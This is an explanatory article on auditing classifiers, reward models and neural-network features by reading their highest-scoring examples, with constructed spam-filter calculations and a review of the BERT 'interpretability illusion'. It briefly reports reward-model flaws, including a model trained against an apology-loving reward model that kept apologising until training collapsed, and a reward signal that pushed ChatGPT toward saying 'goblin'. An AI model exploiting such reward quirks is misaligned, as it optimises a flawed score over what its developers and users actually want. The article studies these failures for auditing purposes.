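# Auditing classifiers and reward models from their highest-scoring examples

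## What the highest-scoring examples can and cannot show

Many machine-learning systems assign numbers to items. A spam filter scores every email, a moderation system scores every post, and thousands of small units inside a neural network each produce a number for every sentence or image. A person who wants to know what such a system has learned can sort the items by their numbers and read the ones at the top. If the twenty emails with the highest spam scores all advertise pills, the filter has probably learned to detect pill advertisements, but the reader can't tell from those twenty emails whether it has also learned to detect other things that score lower.

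A *scorer* here is anything that gives each item a single number, and its *top-k examples* are the k items with the highest scores in a given collection. Classifiers, reward models and the units inside networks are all scorers. A classifier estimates whether an item has some property. For example, the spam classifier in Google's online machine-learning course outputs a number from 0 to 1, where 0.75 means a 75% chance that the email is spam. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for the quality of the response. Developers use this number to train chatbots.

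A neuron's score for an item is its *activation*, the value the network computes at that point. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for any function that turns the network's input into one number. That includes *directions*, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. A *feature* is a direction that researchers treat as a detector of something. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a few active parts at a time. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a model that sorts news articles into four subjects. The model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by 768 numbers, and their autoencoder has 6,144 features, 8 of which are active on any one token. The features come without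 labels, so someone has to work out what each one stands for.

People usually interpret a neuron or feature by reading the examples that activate it most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) trace this practice to work on image networks in the mid-2010s, then describe a neuron in the language model BERT whose strongest sentences had a different theme in each text collection. The practice continues in the tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built, which shows a feature's highest activations by default. For *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method that writes explanations of features automatically, annotators worked from at most 12 snippets per feature, ranked by activation. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, seems to get its descriptions the same way. The paper adds that earlier work found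 little improvement from using more than 5 to 10 top samples.

### How reward models get their scores

A reward model's training data usually contain no scores at all. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the typical procedure: developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, people mark the one they prefer, and training adjusts the model so that preferred responses tend to get higher numbers. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Write r for the score, x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

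$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on score differences. This method is still used for large models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which presents a family of reasoning models, applies it to a 72-billion-parameter language model with one added layer that outputs the score.

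The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no probability. A raw score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and the training objective does not determine how the scores of answers to different prompts should compare. A top-k list pooled over many prompts may partly reflect which prompts have high-scoring answers in general.

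Labellers' choices are also weaker evidence than they seem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that labellers may prefer a longer response because it seems more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. Reward models seem to learn similar preferences. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the example of a wordy, step-by-step but wrong answer to a mathematics problem, which a reward model placed at the 99.8th percentile of all scored responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model in training kept apologising until the training run collapsed.

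Errors like these do the most damage at the top of the range, because training favors the highest-scoring responses. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known result that the ideal outcome of fine-tuning multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ (and rescales), where r is the response's score and β sets the penalty for drifting away from the original model. With β at 0.1, a response that scores 1 becomes about 148 times more likely relative to one that scores 0.5. The paper then calculates the effect of reversing part of the reward model's ranking. When the best responses were ranked in reverse, the tuned model's win rate looked acceptable at first but collapsed with further tuning. When the reward model ordered only the top 10% correctly, the result came close to the optimum at moderate amounts of tuning. The same holds for *best-of-N*,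 where a system generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The highest-scoring examples are therefore more worth reading for a reward model than for a spam filter. But the highest-scoring responses in an existing dataset need not resemble the new ones that fine-tuning produces. A harmful preference also need not be conspicuous in any list of top-scoring responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal, meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, that tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other responses to the same task. This preference appeared in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI found it by comparing responses with and without the words, after users and staff had noticed the models' odd vocabulary. A consistent preference like this could change a model's style even if responses containing those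 words never filled a top-k list.

### Thresholds, flags and a table of counts

A classifier's score usually triggers an action when it exceeds a *threshold*. A spam filter, for example, might move an email to the spam folder if its score exceeds 0.8. A *flagged item* is one that scores above the threshold. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that have the property the classifier is meant to detect, *recall* is the share of items with the property that the classifier flags, and *prevalence* is the share of all items that have the property.

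Prevalence can be very low. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Take a million messages at that rate, and an invented classifier that looks for them:

| | Has the property | Lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
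| Not flagged | 100 | 998,900 | 999,000 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Recall is 400 out of 500, or 80%. The classifier gets only 700 messages in a million wrong, yet most of its flags are false. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease and a test is right 99% of the time, then among a million people the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, along with 9,999 who are healthy. According to Google's course, raising the threshold tends to reduce false flags and increase misses, so a developer can usually raise precision by accepting lower recall.

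### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor of this classifier may want to know what it responds to, how often its flags are right, or what it misses. These questions are easy to confuse, and the top-k examples provide much more evidence about some than others.

The highest-scoring examples show nothing about the classifier's misses. The 100 missed messages score below the threshold, and a list of the 50 or 500 highest scores contains none of them. They are hard to find by any method because they make up about one in 10,000 of the unflagged messages, and even estimating their number takes more careful sampling.

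The highest-scoring examples are poor evidence of how often a classifier's flags are right. If a classifier flags 1,000 messages and 600 of the flags are false, the fifty highest-scoring messages may still all be real cases, provided the score orders the messages well. An auditor who reads only those fifty has measured precision at the top, which may be much higher than precision across all the flags. To estimate overall precision, the auditor could read fifty flags drawn at random from the thousand, which would take no longer and would turn up about 20 real cases.

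People generally read the highest-scoring examples to learn what the scorer responds to. The examples show that items of this kind are enough for a very high score, but not that other kinds score low. Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy case with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active only on the first three. "Pet" and "animal" both describe all three active pictures, so a reader who sees only those cannot choose between the two descriptions. The picture of the bear rules out "animal", because a bear is an animal and the neuron is inactive on it. Yet according to the same paper, perhaps the most common way to evaluate descriptions of neurons is to show people the most strongly activating inputs and ask whether a description fits. This method measures only the share of active items that contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues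 call that share recall because they treat the description as a predictor of the neuron, but it is precision for an auditor who treats the neuron as a detector of pets.

In the toy case the description is too broad, but in practice a description can just as easily be too narrow. In the news classifier that Kerrigan and colleagues studied, one feature's top examples all concern nuclear weapons. At lower activations it responds to troops in Afghanistan, an Israeli report of an attack and a threat from Pakistan, so it seems to track something more like international conflict in general. The name "nuclear weapons" fits all the top examples but would mislead anyone who used it to predict when the feature is active. Another feature's top examples suggest that it detects the Space Shuttle, but examples further down include a space probe, *Star Trek* fans and a sentence in which somebody "shuttled"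 between places.

### Why auditors read the top anyway

Auditors read the highest-scoring examples mostly because a random sample turns up so few real cases. A random thousand of the million messages in the table would contain half a real case on average, and there is a 61% chance that it would contain none. An auditor would have to read about 20,000 messages to see ten real cases. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with images. Most concepts are so rare that a small random sample is likely to miss them entirely, while labelling the whole collection to check one description of one neuron would cost around $600 with three raters per image. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) describe a similar problem with errors in deployed classifiers in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified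 Importance Sampling*. Computing a million scores, by contrast, takes only machine time, and the top of the sorted list is dense with the kinds of message that score highest.

A more principled defence of reading only the highest-scoring examples is that a feature's low activations tend to be noisier and less important than its high ones, as Kerrigan and colleagues remark, so a reader who ignores them may not lose much. This argument has some force for features, because a weak activation often has a weak effect on the rest of the network, but much less for a classifier with a threshold. A message that scores just above the threshold triggers the same action as the highest-scoring message in the collection, and if most flagged messages score just above it, they account for most of the system's actions.

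### Several concepts at once

A *concept* is a property that a labeller can judge present or absent in an item. An item can contain several concepts, and a scorer can respond to several. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called *polysemantic*. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) give the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. Their method for splitting such units starts with the image regions that activate the unit most strongly, on the premise that these regions will include all of its concepts. That premise may usually hold, but if dogs activate the unit more strongly than violins or oceans do, a short enough list will contain only dogs, and people are unlikely to read a list long enough to include the violins. Features are commonly given a single description each, which makes the problem worse. Kopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capturing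 Polysemanticity with PRISM* that one description leaves no room for the other things the feature responds to.

Ordinary items also combine several features. A photograph of a dog on a beach contains both a dog and an ocean, which is one reason Bağcı and colleagues work with regions of images instead of whole images. A chatbot's answer can be long, confident, apologetic and wrong. OpenAI notes that some ChatGPT messages show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

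Suppose a labeller reads the highest-scoring messages of a self-harm classifier and finds signs of self-harm in every one. If the same messages also show emotional reliance, even correct labels cannot show whether the scores came from self-harm, emotional reliance or both. Reading two hundred such messages instead of twenty will not help. The labeller needs messages that contain one concept without the other, and these rank lower if each concept adds to the score.

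## A constructed example: how a score that mixes two concepts looks uniform at the top

Nobody knows exactly what a real system's flagged items contain, because nobody has labelled them all. We can calculate the full contents of an invented collection and compare them with the top of the ranking. The two collections below belong to imaginary spam filters, whose scores are raw numbers that can exceed 1. Converting the scores to probabilities would not change the order of the emails, so the top-k examples would be the same.

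### Two kinds of spam with different spread

Suppose a filter gives high scores to 1,000 pill advertisements (concept A) and 9,000 fake invoices (concept B). Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a mean of 3. The pill advertisements range from blatant to subtle, while the invoices all follow a similar template. The advertisements' scores therefore vary more, with a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.5 for the invoices. The filter flags every email that scores above 3, and no other emails score that high.

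Half of each kind scores above the average, so the filter flags 500 pill advertisements and 4,500 invoices. For pill advertisements, a score of 5 is two standard deviations above the average. About 2.3% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so about 23 of the 1,000 advertisements score above 5. For invoices, the same score is four standard deviations above the average. Only about one invoice in 32,000 would score that high, so the expected number among 9,000 is 0.3.

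| Score above | Pill advertisements (A) | Fake invoices (B) | Share that are A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 0.3 | 99% |
| 4.5 | 67 | 12 | 85% |
| 4 | 159 | 205 | 44% |
| 3.5 | 309 | 1,428 | 18% |
| 3 | 500 | 4,500 | 10% |

An auditor who reads the 23 highest-scoring emails will probably see only pill advertisements, and will probably conclude that the filter detects pill advertising. But pill advertisements are only a tenth of what the filter flags. The auditor has labelled every email correctly, and a second labeller would choose the same labels.

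The mixture changes quickly because the bell curve falls off with the square of the distance from the average. At a score d points above 3, the number of pill advertisements for each invoice is

$$\frac{A}{B} = \frac{1}{18}\,e^{1.5\,d^2}$$

At a score of 3, the average for both kinds, there are 18 invoices for every pill advertisement, because invoices are nine times as numerous and their scores are clustered twice as tightly around the average. The two kinds are equally common at about 4.4, and at 5 there are 22 pill advertisements for every invoice.

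Pill advertisements could dominate the top scores even if invoices had the higher average. If the average pill advertisement scored only 2.5, the filter would flag about 310 of them along with the 4,500 invoices, but about 6 pill advertisements would score above 5, compared with only 0.3 invoices on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) derives the general rule for picking the highest-scoring of many chatbot answers. When scores are normally distributed, the group with the larger standard deviation almost always supplies the maximum once there are enough items, whatever the averages are. The averages determine which group supplies it only when the standard deviations are equal.

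Searching a bigger collection can therefore make the top-k examples less representative. With ten times as many emails of both kinds, the top 23 would all score above about 5.8, and the chance of finding an invoice among them would fall from about one in four to less than one in a thousand.

### Unequal spread outside the example

The same thing happens in ordinary statistics. In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer (2007) compared test scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools and found that 6 of the 50 best schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected if size made no difference. Foundations had been paying to split up large schools partly because of figures like these. But 9 of the 50 worst schools were also among the smallest, and fifth-grade scores were unrelated to size overall. An average over few pupils varies more than an average over many, so small schools turn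 up at both ends. A scorer that averages over the words of a text could put disproportionately many short texts at the top for the same reason.

Unequal spread is also plausible inside language models. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied directions that represent known concepts in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers pass information between tokens through a step called attention. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, attention widens the gaps between high scores faster than the gaps between lower ones. The scores of tokens that express a concept then develop a long upper tail, while many of them still overlap with the scores of unrelated tokens. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from items without it.

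The extreme scores in that study were good evidence that the concept was present. On one set of photographs, a detector that used only the extreme scores had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83, against 0.69 for the next best method. So an auditor can often trust the highest scores to pick out examples that contain the concept. The study tested one known concept at a time and did not measure how often two concepts in the same unit differ in spread. But the strength of the effect depends on how closely the attention step lines up with a given concept, so tails of different lengths would not be surprising.

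A neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 resembles the spam example. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, divided its activations into eight equal ranges and charted the kinds of image in each. The top contained snow and skiing, while lower ranges, which held far more images, contained dog-like animals. Methods that describe a neuron from its strongest images produced descriptions that covered the snow but not the dogs. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, had already noted that some neurons change abruptly between medium and strong activations. The "nuclear weapons" feature in the news classifier followed a similar pattern, which Kerrigan and colleagues call common.

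Researchers disagree about how much the lower range matters. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, gives the usual defence of relying on strong activations, which is that they affect the model's behavior most. Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect for image neurons by setting each neuron to zero and recording how the network's accuracy and errors changed. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly, out of 50,000, accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect, and the top tenth for 31%. The two claims are compatible because each of the 15 images had nearly nine times the average effect, but together they were a tiny share of the 50,000.

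### Two properties that add to one score

A different mechanism can make the highest-scoring examples look uniform even when two concepts affect the score equally. Suppose a second filter processes a million emails. It adds 2 points if an email mentions pills and 2 points if it contains a shortened link. The rest of the email adds random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Each property occurs in 1% of emails, independently of the other, and the filter flags every email that scores above 1.5.

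One percent of 1% is one in 10,000, so 100 emails have both properties, with an average score of 4. Another 19,800 have exactly one and average 2. The remaining 980,100 have neither and average 0.

| Score above | Both properties | Exactly one | Neither | Share with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 0.6 | 0 | 99% |
| 3.5 | 84 | 27 | 0 | 76% |
| 3 | 98 | 450 | 0 | 18% |
| 2 | 100 | 9,900 | 31 | 1% |
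| 1.5 | 100 | 16,658 | 1,323 | 0.6% |

Nearly all of the 50 highest-scoring emails mention pills and contain a shortened link, compared with about one in 180 of the 18,000 flagged emails. Even if the two properties occurred together ten times as often as independence implies, only about 6% of flagged emails would have both.

The filter flags 84% of the emails that have just one of the properties. An auditor who notices both properties may wrongly conclude that it flags only emails that have both, and so expect it to let through an email about pills with no shortened link.

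An auditor may make a different mistake and notice only the pills, since most people asked what the emails have in common would probably write "pills" and overlook the links. That label fits all 50 emails, but only 47% of the flagged emails mention pills. About 8,300 others contain a shortened link but don't mention pills. If some of those are harmless newsletters, a developer who trusts the label won't know why the filter keeps flagging them. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the Claude study, describes a similar hypothetical feature that adds together the Golden Gate Bridge and positive sentiment. Someone who didn't know about the sentiment part would understand the feature only when the bridge contributed strongly.

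Some automatic methods describe a neuron with a logical formula, such as "cat OR dog", after setting a threshold that divides its activations into on and off. For the second filter, the best formula is "pills AND link" if the threshold is 4, but "pills OR link" if it is 1.5. The filter uses neither rule, since it just adds points.

Oikarinen and Weng prefer weighted sums partly because a formula needs an on/off division, which discards information. They give each neuron a short list of weighted concepts, fitted to the whole range of activations. For ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.38, about twice that of the best of the earlier methods they tested. Those methods gave each neuron a single description, so the result is better evidence for using several concepts than for adding them up. A correlation of 0.38 also leaves most of the variation unexplained.

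### What thirty random flags reveal

Both auditors would do better to draw 30 emails at random from everything their filter flagged. In the first example, the sample would contain about 27 invoices and 3 pill advertisements, so the auditor would see that the filter mostly flags invoices. The main risk is that the sample happens to contain no pill advertisements.

That risk is easy to calculate. If a concept appears in a share p of the flagged items, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability

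$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n$$

For the pill advertisements, p is 10%, so the chance that 30 draws miss them all is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The formula assumes that every flagged item is equally likely to be drawn, which is not true of a top-k list.

Other fields use the same calculation. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) describe its use in interview research in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*. A theme that one person in five would mention has a 95% chance of coming up at least once in 14 interviews. *Defining reference values for the gut microbiota in a Southern European population* starts from a fixed sample size. With 250 samples, the study had a 95% chance of detecting any given microbe present in at least 1.2% of the population.

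To have a 95% chance of seeing a concept at least once, an auditor needs roughly 3/p draws, where p is the concept's share of flags: 29 draws for a share of 10%, 149 for 2%, and 299 for 1%. Thirty draws are therefore enough to find the main things a filter flags but not the rare ones, since the chance of seeing a concept with a 2% share is only 45%. An auditor who sees no example of a concept in 30 draws can conclude only that its share is probably below about 10%.

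The formula also assumes that the labeller notices the concept when it is there. Weller and colleagues found that ten interviews produced 95% of the most important ideas on a topic when people listed everything they could think of, but only 53% when each person gave three answers. Labelling emails is a different task, but it probably has the same problem, and a labeller who writes down only the most obvious property of each email may overlook the shortened links in a random sample too.

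In the second example, 30 random flags would contain about 14 emails with only pills, 14 with only a link and 2 with neither. A careful labeller would see that pills and links both matter and that the filter doesn't require both. But there is an 85% chance that the sample would include no email with both, so it probably wouldn't show that emails with both score higher than emails with only one. The top 50 show this clearly, so they are worth reading too.

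A property can also be common among flagged emails without the filter responding to it. Most flagged emails may contain a greeting, but so do most other emails. Pills stand out because they appear in 47% of flagged emails but 1% of all emails, and an auditor needs a sample of ordinary email to find the 1% figure.

### When the top is representative

If a scorer responds to one concept, a reader can usually name it correctly from the top examples, though the name may be too narrow. Oikarinen and Weng describe another ResNet-50 neuron that responds mostly to birds, but to different types at different activation levels.

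When a score mixes several concepts, the top-scoring items have the same expected mixture as the rest if the scores for each concept have the same distribution and few items contain more than one concept. This holds even if some concepts are more common than others. If the pill advertisements in the first example had the same spread of scores as the invoices, about 2 of the top 23 emails would be pill advertisements, as in a random sample of 23. Yano and colleagues expect such an exact match between two groups to be very rare in practice.

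Even when both kinds have the same spread, the top examples can misrepresent the mix of flags. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the average score of pill advertisements is raised to 3.5, pill advertisements make up 16% of the flags but 65% of the top 35. An auditor can't check either concept's spread or average from the top examples, because these depend on items further down.

Reading further down the list helps, but slowly. In the first example, doubling the list from 23 emails to 46 lowers its lowest score only from 5 to about 4.7 and adds about three invoices. The auditor would have to read some 280 emails before invoices made up half of the total. Even the top 1,000 would be 25% pill advertisements, two and a half times their true share. Scores near the top of a bell curve are so sparse that each further step down in score takes many more emails. Yano and colleagues use a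 consequence of the same fact: the highest of n normally distributed scores is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, so it rises very slowly as n grows.

In the second example, a longer list helps sooner. About 19 of the top 100 emails have only one of the two properties, which should be enough to make an auditor doubt that the filter requires both. The filter's other errors are the roughly 7% of its flags that have neither pills nor a link, and the first of these typically ranks below some 4,000 other emails. A random sample of 30 flags has a 90% chance of including at least one.

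## A BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the text collection

The choice of text collection can mislead an auditor. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked up the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The top sentences among questions from the website Quora seemed to be about song titles. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events, with dates, and those from novels had something else in common. Each pattern was clear enough that a researcher with only one of these collections would have had little reason to doubt it. They call this an "interpretability illusion" and test how common it is.

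### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The neurons in this study are positions in that list at BERT's final layer, so a neuron's score for a sentence is just one of the numbers. For a direction with weights w₁, …, w_d, the score of a sentence with embedding x₁, …, x_d is

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

A single neuron is the direction with a weight of 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else. A *random direction* has random weights, which do not depend on BERT's training.

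The study used 624,712 sentences from four collections. For each neuron and each random direction, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring sentences in a collection as one set. The collections averaged about 156,000 sentences, so a set of ten is about one sentence in 16,000. The researchers also made sets of randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators read the sets and judged whether each had a pattern.

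The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it held top-scoring sentences or random ones. Hiding an item's score and how it was selected from the labeller is called *blind labelling*. People who know they are reading a neuron's top sentences expect a theme, and will probably find one. Blinding also requires random sets, because an annotator who sees only top-scoring sets will soon guess where they come from. Even with both kinds mixed, blinding is imperfect, since a very uniform set is probably not random.

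| Sets of sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences of 25 neurons | 80% |
| Top sentences of 33 random directions | 82% |
| 29 sets of random sentences | 14% |

The annotators found about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, where a neuron with one stable meaning would have had one. On average, about 3.2 of a neuron's four sets (80%) had a pattern, so a new collection usually brought a new pattern, as it did for neuron 221.

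### Why the random directions matter most

If the researchers had compared the neurons only with the random sentences, which many auditors would consider a good control, the gap between 80% and 14% would have looked like strong evidence that BERT's neurons have meanings. The gap is far too large to be luck, even with only 29 random sets.

Annotators also found patterns in 82% of the top sets for random directions, just as often as for neurons, even though training never singled those directions out. A pattern in a neuron's top sentences therefore can't show that the neuron is a meaningful unit of the model, because sorting the sentences by almost any combination of BERT's activations would have produced a pattern too. The results for random sentences rule out the explanation that annotators see patterns in everything, but not the explanation that ranking by any direction gathers similar sentences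 together.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks represent more features than they have neurons, that the BERT paper gives no confidence intervals. For the comparison of 80% with 82%, a rough calculation that treats each neuron and each random direction as a single observation allows a true gap of about 20 percentage points in either direction, so the study doesn't establish that neurons and random directions are equally likely to show patterns. But even if random directions showed patterns only 60% of the time, a pattern would still be poor evidence about a neuron.

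A more charitable reading of the result is that random directions carry real information too. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* explains that, in mathematical theories of transformers, individual coordinates of the *residual stream* (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to) should be no more likely to encode information than random directions. If so, neurons of this kind shouldn't be expected to beat random directions. In practice, this prediction is wrong and the coordinates do have some special status, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to the way Adam, the standard training algorithm, rescales each coordinate separately. The BERT annotators evidently couldn't detect that status by reading ten sentences at a time.

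A later paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which documents another kind of interpretability illusion, attributes the conflicting results across collections to subtle polysemanticity, with each collection bringing out a different one of the neuron's concepts. This fits neuron 221 well enough. It fits the random directions less well, because if they are polysemantic too, then nearly every direction is, and the term no longer distinguishes a special kind of neuron. Polysemantic neurons are part of the evidence that networks pack many features into few dimensions. Shi and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, that descriptions changing with the text collection could also explain some of that evidence.

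The random-direction control can also be used on whole classifiers. An auditor of a spam filter could rank the same emails with a second scorer that has random weights, mix its top lists with the real filter's, and ask labellers to describe each one. If the labellers describe the random scorer's lists just as confidently, their descriptions of the real filter's lists deserve less trust.

### Three causes

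Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the collections, which each cover only a small part of the range of sentences people could write. Quora users ask questions and seldom write sentences like those in an encyclopaedia's history articles, so a neuron that responded most to dated events would have to show some other pattern on Quora. BERT's embeddings also place each collection in its own region of the space. The ten highest-scoring sentences in a collection come from the edge of its region, and the kinds of sentences found there differ between collections.

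The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar embeddings. On a map, the ten towns furthest in any one direction are often close together, so they share a climate and perhaps a dialect, but the direction doesn't stand for the dialect. This clustering isn't guaranteed in hundreds of dimensions, because two sentences can both lie far along one direction and be far apart in all the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore measured it. Their locality score, which reflects how much sentences cluster with their neighbours, was 0.026, against 0.010 in the comparison group. The difference is clear, but it doesn't show how much of the illusion comes from clustering.

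Clustering explains why the random directions did so well. Ten neighbouring sentences near the edge of the Quora region may all mention songs, and an annotator who labels them "song titles" has described them correctly. The mistake is to treat that description of one part of the region as a description of the neuron.

The third cause is that annotators see patterns too readily. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and only one did in another 38%, so at least one found a pattern in about half of the sets. The average annotator found one in about 33%, and requiring both to agree cut this rate of false patterns to 14%. (Better ways of combining unreliable ratings appear with the image studies below.) The two annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, so a study with only one annotator could have reported quite different numbers.

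Overeager annotators are probably the least important of the three causes. If they would have found a pattern in 14% of top-scoring sets regardless of their contents, then about 77% of the neurons' sets had a pattern for some other reason ((0.80 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.77). The figure for the random directions is 79%. Careful annotators would have lowered all the numbers in the table a little, but the neurons and random directions would still have looked alike.

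Outliers could also contribute to the illusion. The 1% of Quora sentences with the most distant embeddings filled 48% of the places in the top sets. This is the geometric version of unequal spread in the constructed example. A sentence whose embedding lies far from the rest will score very high on some directions and very low on others, so a few odd sentences can rank at the top for many different neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the illusion persisted after they removed the outliers, and that the sentences that replaced them also formed patterns.

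### When a meaningful direction shows no pattern

An annotator can also make the opposite error and miss a direction that has meaning. The BERT paper describes a direction that mixes ten concepts. An annotator would take it for noise because its top sentences show no pattern.

In an idealised case, each of the ten top places is equally likely to go to any of the ten concepts. The set will then contain six or seven different concepts on average, and the most common one will typically appear only two or three times, so no single description will fit. With fifty sentences, each concept would appear about five times, and a patient labeller could sort them into groups. A longer list helps much sooner here than in the first spam example.

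Ten sentences are thus too few to conclude that a neuron has no meaning. An annotator who must answer "pattern" or "no pattern" also can't record that there seem to be several patterns. Letting annotators name more than one pattern per set would at least reveal a mixture of two or three concepts.

### Broader collections and written-to-order examples

The obvious remedy for narrow collections is to use several, or one that is broad. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a large collection assembled from many smaller ones, and argues for two reasons that its neurons may avoid the illusion. Each neuron promotes one particular next word, so it should behave more consistently than BERT's general-purpose neurons. Each neuron's top examples also came from at least two of the smaller collections.

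Counting sources takes little effort, and a pattern that holds in both source code and court opinions is more convincing than one that holds only in Quora questions. But requiring only two sources is a lenient test, and pooling collections adds a risk. If one part of the pool produces more extreme scores than the rest, it will fill most of the top places, and the auditor will unintentionally be reading a narrow collection again. The paper acknowledges that a neuron whose highest activations occur only in one kind of text could still mislead, and it leaves activations below the top range to future work. Ranking each source separately, as the BERT study did, prevents one source from crowding out the others.

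*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) trains a language model to take a direction as input and write text that activates it, so no collection has to be searched. The text in a collection wasn't written to activate a given direction, so even the best examples may activate it only weakly, or incidentally while being about something else. Generated text could show what neuron 221 responds to most strongly outside Quora, Wikipedia and novels. However, this method also finds only the top of the range, so it can't show how the neuron responds to ordinary sentences.

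As Shi and colleagues explain, testing a description on a new collection can reject one that holds only in a single collection, but it can't show that the model uses the direction for anything. Adding more text doesn't change this. Showing that the model uses the direction takes an experiment in which someone changes the direction's value and watches what the model does.

### Random controls on newer models

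Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the random-direction control on features from sparse autoencoders, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. An autoencoder's encoder sets how active each feature is on a given piece of text, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the model's activations. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. A language model then described 200 features of each autoencoder, using up to 15 top-activating passages per feature. A second model used each description to predict which of 100 new passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did, at varying strengths, so random guessing would score 0.5.

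Normally trained features averaged 0.90, and features whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values averaged 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on tests like this one don't guarantee that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

That seems right but incomplete, because these features are less random than BERT's random directions. Their encoders were trained, so training still affected which passages activated each feature. The decoder directions could also change, as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above, which allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training. The version with a random, fixed encoder is closer to the BERT control, and it did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. So truly random features no longer look like learned ones.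 This may be due to the test rather than the features, since predicting which new passages will activate a feature is harder than noticing that ten sentences have something in common, and BERT's neurons were never tested that way.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model itself. They replaced the learned weights of Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers with the same mean and variance, and trained autoencoders on the randomised models. A language model wrote explanations for 100 features of each autoencoder and judged whether marked words in other passages fitted them. In the largest model, features from the randomised versions scored about as well as features from the trained one, but the gap was wider in small models. When the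 researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of words, scores fell almost to chance.

The comparison with noise suggests that features from a randomised network can be explained well because the network still turns the same word into the same numbers each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that detects that word, and "the word *river*" may be an accurate description of it, even though the network never learned that feature. Features from the randomised models tended to respond to one word or a few, and they did not become more complex in later layers, whereas the trained model's features did. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running randomised baselines and measuring how abstract features are, because the average explanation score does not capture this difference.

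### Four ways to change a feature's score

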